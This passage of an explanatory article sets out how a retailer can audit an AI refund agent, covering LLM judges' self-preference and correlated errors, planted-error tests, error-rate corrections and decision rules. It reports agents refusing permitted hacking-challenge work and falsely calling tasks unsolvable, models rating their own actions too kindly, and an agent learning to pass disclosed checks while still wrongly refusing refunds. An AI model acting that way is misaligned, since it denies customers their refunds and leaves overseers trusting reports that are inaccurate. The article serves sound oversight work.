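error rate = (flag rate − false-flag rate) ÷ (recall − false-flag rate).

With 10% of tasks flagged, this gives 6.8%, which is correct. But suppose the new version writes more convincing messages, and the screen now catches only 40% of its failures. If the screen again flags 1,000 tasks, the formula still gives 6.8%, but the true rate is 13.4%.

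In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) compared 20 pairs of coding agent versions on 250 programming tasks, using language models as judges and automated tests as the reference. Correcting the judges with error rates from the old version raised the typical error in the estimated difference between versions from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. The judges also accepted a larger share of failed solutions from more capable agents, so a screen may miss a larger share of an agent's failures as the agent improves.

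Ameur and colleagues got a similar result when they applied one correction to four agents in a partly simulated test. The correction was off by as much as 24.5 points for one agent and never ranked all four correctly in 250 attempts. Estimates based on random human reviews had an average bias of less than 0.3 points.

The retailer therefore needs to review a new random sample after every update. Reading 116 tasks takes about 19 hours, but the auditor can't tell whether a customer's problem stayed solved until 14 days after the money should have arrived. If the developer updates the agent every week, each version will be replaced before its review is finished. The retailer could ask for less frequent updates, or continue to have people approve the larger refunds until the new version passes.

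## Testing the auditor and acting on the findings

A reviewer can read all 10,000 of the retailer's tasks and still miss errors. Auditors call this *nonsampling risk*. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 530* (2022), Ireland's version of the international sampling standard, defines it as the risk of a wrong conclusion for any reason other than sampling risk. According to the PCAOB, this risk can arise when an auditor chooses a check that can't reveal the error or looks at the error without recognising it.

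The PCAOB thinks good planning and supervision can make this risk negligible, but that may be optimistic when the reviewer is a language model. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. The automated quality check passed all 100 simulated conversations in one batch, but a person who read the transcripts confirmed 23 defects.

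The LLM judge behind the check had flagged a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. Of those notes, 114 described faults in the shopping cart or the order confirmation. The judge's scoring form had no category for such faults, so it filed 113 of the 114 under "brand voice". The pass or fail verdict depended only on crashes and a few fixed tests, so none of the notes changed it. The simulated customers were more difficult than ordinary ones, so the check might miss fewer problems in normal use. The retailer should still trace one flagged error through to the person who is supposed to act on it.

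### Who may audit

The agent shouldn't audit itself. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models tend to rate an action they have just taken as more correct or less risky than when they rate the same action in a fresh conversation. So asking the agent at the end of a chat whether it handled a refund properly is a poor check.

A fresh conversation with the same model is better, but models favour their own work there too. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had models mark work against criteria that ordinary code could verify. Some judges were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass work that failed a criterion if the work was their own. The effect varied a lot between models and was clearer for code than for simple writing instructions. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study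 of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answers higher than outside judges did, even with the authors' names hidden.

So the retailer should use a different model or a person, but it shouldn't expect a different model to make different mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that were each right 91–93% of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

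Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for this overlap. If two reviewers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the errors, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, then

share that both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of the agent's 200 errors. If their misses are independent, 4% of the errors, or 8, get past both reviewers. If their misses have a correlation of 0.56, 13%, or 26, get past both.

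Choosing a model from another developer may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer made more similar errors, but Hossain and colleagues found that models from different developers were about as correlated as models from the same one. When Gorbett and colleagues paired models from different families, the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine models carried about as much information as two independent ones. On one dataset, their unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time.

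Combining different kinds of check seems to work better than relying on one. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted faults in the work of medical agents. A check of the outcome caught 91% of them, but it passed all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a required laboratory check. A rule-based check of the steps caught 71%, and a majority vote of LLM judges caught 87%. The rules and the judges together caught 97%, and adding the outcome check raised this to 100%.

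Any reviewer needs the payment company's own records, because two reviewers who read the same false summary will probably both believe it. A vendor that earns money for each resolved ticket shouldn't choose the reviewer or the sample.

### Do two reviewers agree?

In a *blind double review*, two reviewers judge the same tasks without seeing each other's verdicts. Zhang and colleagues had two people review 80 conversations this way, with the automated judge's results removed.

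| | Second reviewer found a defect | Second reviewer found none |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer found a defect | 8 | 7 |
| First reviewer found none | 1 | 64 |

The reviewers agreed on 72 of 80 conversations, or 90%. That sounds better than it is, because most conversations had no defect. Two people who flagged conversations at random, at the same rates as these reviewers, would agree 74.2% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* adjusts for this:

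kappa = (90 − 74.2) ÷ (100 − 74.2) = 0.61,

where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. With only 80 conversations, the 95% interval runs from 0.33 to 0.83.

The table may be more useful than the kappa. The second reviewer found only 8 of the 15 defects that the first reported, and most of the disagreements were over real defects that one of them had missed, so human review is also an imperfect standard.

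Agreement also doesn't prove that anyone is right, since both reviewers may be working from the same outdated refund policy.

### Labels held back from the instructions

The people who write an LLM judge's instructions usually improve them by looking at the judge's mistakes. If they then test the judge on the same tasks, it will look better than it is.

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for building and testing such a judge. The seven steps are to define the purpose, organise the logs, read some of them, refine the question, develop a scanner (any automated method of finding a pattern in logs), validate it and use the results. To validate the scanner, people label a set of runs, ideally without seeing the scanner's answers. If the scanner reports only the runs it flags, they also label some that it didn't flag.

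In one worked example, agents scored surprisingly badly on 40 hacking challenges. Reading a few runs showed that some agents had refused to do the work. A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" missed refusals that were worded differently, so the researchers had a language model sort the runs into four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. The model chose the right category for 99.0% of 400 labelled runs.

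While reviewing these results, the researchers noticed that some agents had given up and claimed the challenge was unsolvable. They added this behaviour to the definition of an indirect refusal and ran the scanner again on the same validation set. The new definition is probably better, but the second run wasn't a fair test of it, because they had used that set to revise the definition. Kirgis and colleagues recommend testing the final instructions on labels that weren't used to write them.

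The retailer could have people label 400 tasks, use 200 to improve the instructions and set aside the other 200 until the instructions are final. In the worked example, one researcher labelled the runs, which is reasonable for something as clear-cut as a refusal. Judging whether a cracked lid justified a full refund needs at least two people. Dubois and colleagues also advise repeating the validation whenever the scanner's model changes.

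### Planted errors

If 1% of tasks are wrong, an auditor has to read about 5,000 to collect 50 real errors for a test. Planting errors is much quicker. The auditor copies tasks that people have already checked carefully and changes one fact in each copy, such as the amount paid or the customer's order number, without touching the live ledger. The reviewer then gets the altered copies mixed with unaltered tasks.

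The test measures *sensitivity*, the share of errors the reviewer finds (the same as a screen's recall), and *specificity*, the share of correct tasks the reviewer passes. A reviewer that finds 40 of 50 planted errors and passes 198 of 200 correct tasks has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%.

Testing the auditor only on tasks the agent got wrong would be a mistake. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 100 planted errors in research papers but didn't measure false alarms, so a system that objected to everything could have scored well.

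### Correcting for an imperfect reviewer

The auditor can use the two results to correct the error rate that the reviewer reports. The formula is the one that turns a screen's flag rate into an error rate, with 1 − specificity as the false-flag rate:

corrected error rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

This is the *Rogan–Gladen correction*. If the reviewer reads all 10,000 tasks and flags 3%, the corrected rate is (0.03 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.99 − 1), or about 2.5%. That is 253 real errors. The reviewer finds 202 of them and also flags about 98 correct tasks, for a total of 300 flags.

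A reviewer with 99% specificity would flag 1% of a perfect agent's tasks. If that reviewer flags 1% of the audited agent's tasks, the corrected error rate is zero, and the result is indistinguishable from no errors.

Zhang and colleagues point out that a reviewer who never flags anything gives no basis for an estimate, because there is nothing to correct. The formula also fails if the reviewer flags good and bad work equally often, because the denominator is then zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that results become unstable well before that point.

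The auditor's sensitivity and specificity are estimates from small tests. If it finds 40 of 50 planted errors, the 95% interval for its sensitivity is about 67% to 89%. If it passes 198 of 200 correct tasks, the 95% interval for its specificity is about 96.4% to 99.7%.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected rate when 3% are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99% | 2.5% |
| 67% | 99% | 3.0% |
| 89% | 99% | 2.3% |
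| 80% | 99.7% | 3.4% |
| 80% | 96.4% | 0% |

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an interval that combines these uncertainties. For the retailer, it runs from 0% to 4.2%, even though the reviewer read every task. An auditor who treated the 80% and 99% as exact would report 2.1% to 3.0%, which is far too narrow.

Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the false alarms. Planting 500 errors instead of 50 would barely narrow the interval. The quicker remedy is to have a second person check the 300 flagged tasks, which takes 50 hours. If 202 turn out to be real errors, the auditor can divide 2.02% by the sensitivity and ignore specificity. The estimate is still 2.5%, but the range shrinks to 2.3–3.0%.

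This assumes that the reviewer finds planted and real errors equally often. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.5 found 80% of the numerical errors planted in astrophysics papers but only 22% of the citation errors. A single sensitivity figure therefore depends on the mix of error types planted.

Suppose the retailer planted 40 wrong amounts and 10 wrong refusals, and the reviewer found 37 of the wrong amounts and 3 of the wrong refusals. Overall sensitivity is 80%. But if four-fifths of the agent's real errors are wrong refusals, the reviewer finds only 42.5% of all real errors, and the corrected error rate is 4.8% instead of 2.5%. Planting more errors in the same proportions wouldn't fix this. The auditor should plant the kinds of error found in earlier audits and complaints, and report sensitivity separately for each kind.

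Omissions, such as refunds the agent never offered, deserve particular attention because every system in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* struggled with them.

### From one error to its cause

After confirming an error, the auditor has to find out whether it is isolated or systematic. Under the FRC's UK version of the sampling standard, auditors may treat an error as a one-off only in "extremely rare circumstances", which is about as strict as GAO's manual.

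Suppose that in one sampled task, the agent refused a return on day 45. Its trace shows that it had read an old policy page with a 30-day limit, although customers now have 60 days. The auditor searches all returns handled since the limit changed for those refused between day 31 and day 60, much as a bank does in a look-back. A person reads the 140 refusals found and concludes that 110 were wrong.

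The retailer then pays the 110 customers and removes the old page. The auditor should also check whether any other agent uses that page, and read some new refusals to confirm that the fix worked. The 110 errors still count in the error rate for the months when they happened.

If the search finds no other case, the error may be isolated, but it stays in the sample's error count. An unexpectedly high error count can also undermine other parts of the audit. The PCAOB tells auditors to revisit their plans when results contradict the assumptions behind those plans. If the auditor chose a small sample of payments because refunds seemed reliable, and refunds turn out not to be, the payment sample needs to be larger.

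### Setting the consequences beforehand

Managers should agree on what they will do about each possible audit result before they see any results. Otherwise, they can always find a reason to give the agent another month.

Suppose they will accept errors in at most 1% of tasks. With a perfect reviewer, the auditor could sample 776 tasks and allow up to three errors. If the reviewer finds only 80% of errors, the auditor needs 776 ÷ 0.8, or 970 tasks, for the same assurance. The rules could look like this, counting only errors that a second person has confirmed.

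| Errors in 970 tasks | What the result means | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | Upper limit is at most 1% | The agent keeps its authority |
| 4 to 7 | Best estimate is below 1%, but the upper limit is above it | The auditor draws a second, larger sample |
| 8 to 13 | Best estimate is above 1% | A person approves the kinds of refund that went wrong |
| 14 or more | Even the lower limit is above 1% | The agent stops paying refunds |

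When an audit samples in stages, the auditor sets the pass marks at the start, strict enough to keep a bad agent's total chance of passing at 5%.

Some errors are serious enough that the retailer should act on a single case. If the agent sends one customer's address to another, the retailer should that day suspend whatever function allowed it. If the reviewer finds fewer than, say, 70% of the planted errors, the audit is inconclusive, and the retailer should fix the review before judging the agent. An agent that loses authority should get it back only after a corrected version passes an audit of a separate sample of its own work.

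### When the agent learns from the audit

Fixing a faulty policy page is an obvious use of audit results. Using them to train the agent or to decide how much its developer is paid is riskier, because the agent may learn to pass the checks without doing better work.

Suppose the retailer flags every refusal in which the agent didn't open the customer's order, and the developer trains the agent to avoid flags. The agent could learn to open each order and refuse anyway. The flags would disappear, but the same 40 customers a month would still go without their refunds. Using a model to judge and train itself has a similar danger. Pombal and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which a model gets better at satisfying its own preferences instead of doing the task.

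The agent and its developer still need the full refund policy, but the retailer should withhold the sampled tasks, the planted errors and some of the screening rules. Once the developer has trained the agent on a check, that check is no longer a good measure, and the auditor needs a new one.

Comparing disclosed and undisclosed checks can reveal gaming. If the error rate falls from 2% to 0.5% on disclosed checks but stays at 2% in a fresh random sample, the agent has learned to pass the disclosed checks.

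### What the audit report should state

Zhang and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a quality figure from an LLM judge also report the judge's measured recall or correct the figure for it. The same should apply to figures from human reviewers. A report on the retailer's agent might contain the following.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | Did the agent pay or refuse each refund correctly under the policy in force that day? |
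| Population | 10,000 tasks closed in May, checked against the email and chat providers' records; 12 conversations unexplained |
| Agent | One model, prompt and refund tool all month, with versions listed |
| Sample | 970 tasks, drawn at random from the whole month |
| Result | 3 confirmed errors; no tasks with missing evidence |
| Reviewer | A person outside the team that runs the agent, with payment records from the payment company |
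| Test of the reviewer | 40 of 50 planted errors found, with results for each kind; blind second review of 100 tasks, kappa 0.70 |
| Corrected error rate | About 0.4%, with an upper limit of 1.0%, or 1.2% if the reviewer finds only 67% of errors |
| Causes and repairs | One outdated policy page; 110 customers paid after a full search; two errors with no other cases found |
| Decision | The agent keeps its authority, under rules the managers set in April using the 80% sensitivity figure |
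| Not covered | Whether customers were satisfied; refunds still pending; any later version of the agent |
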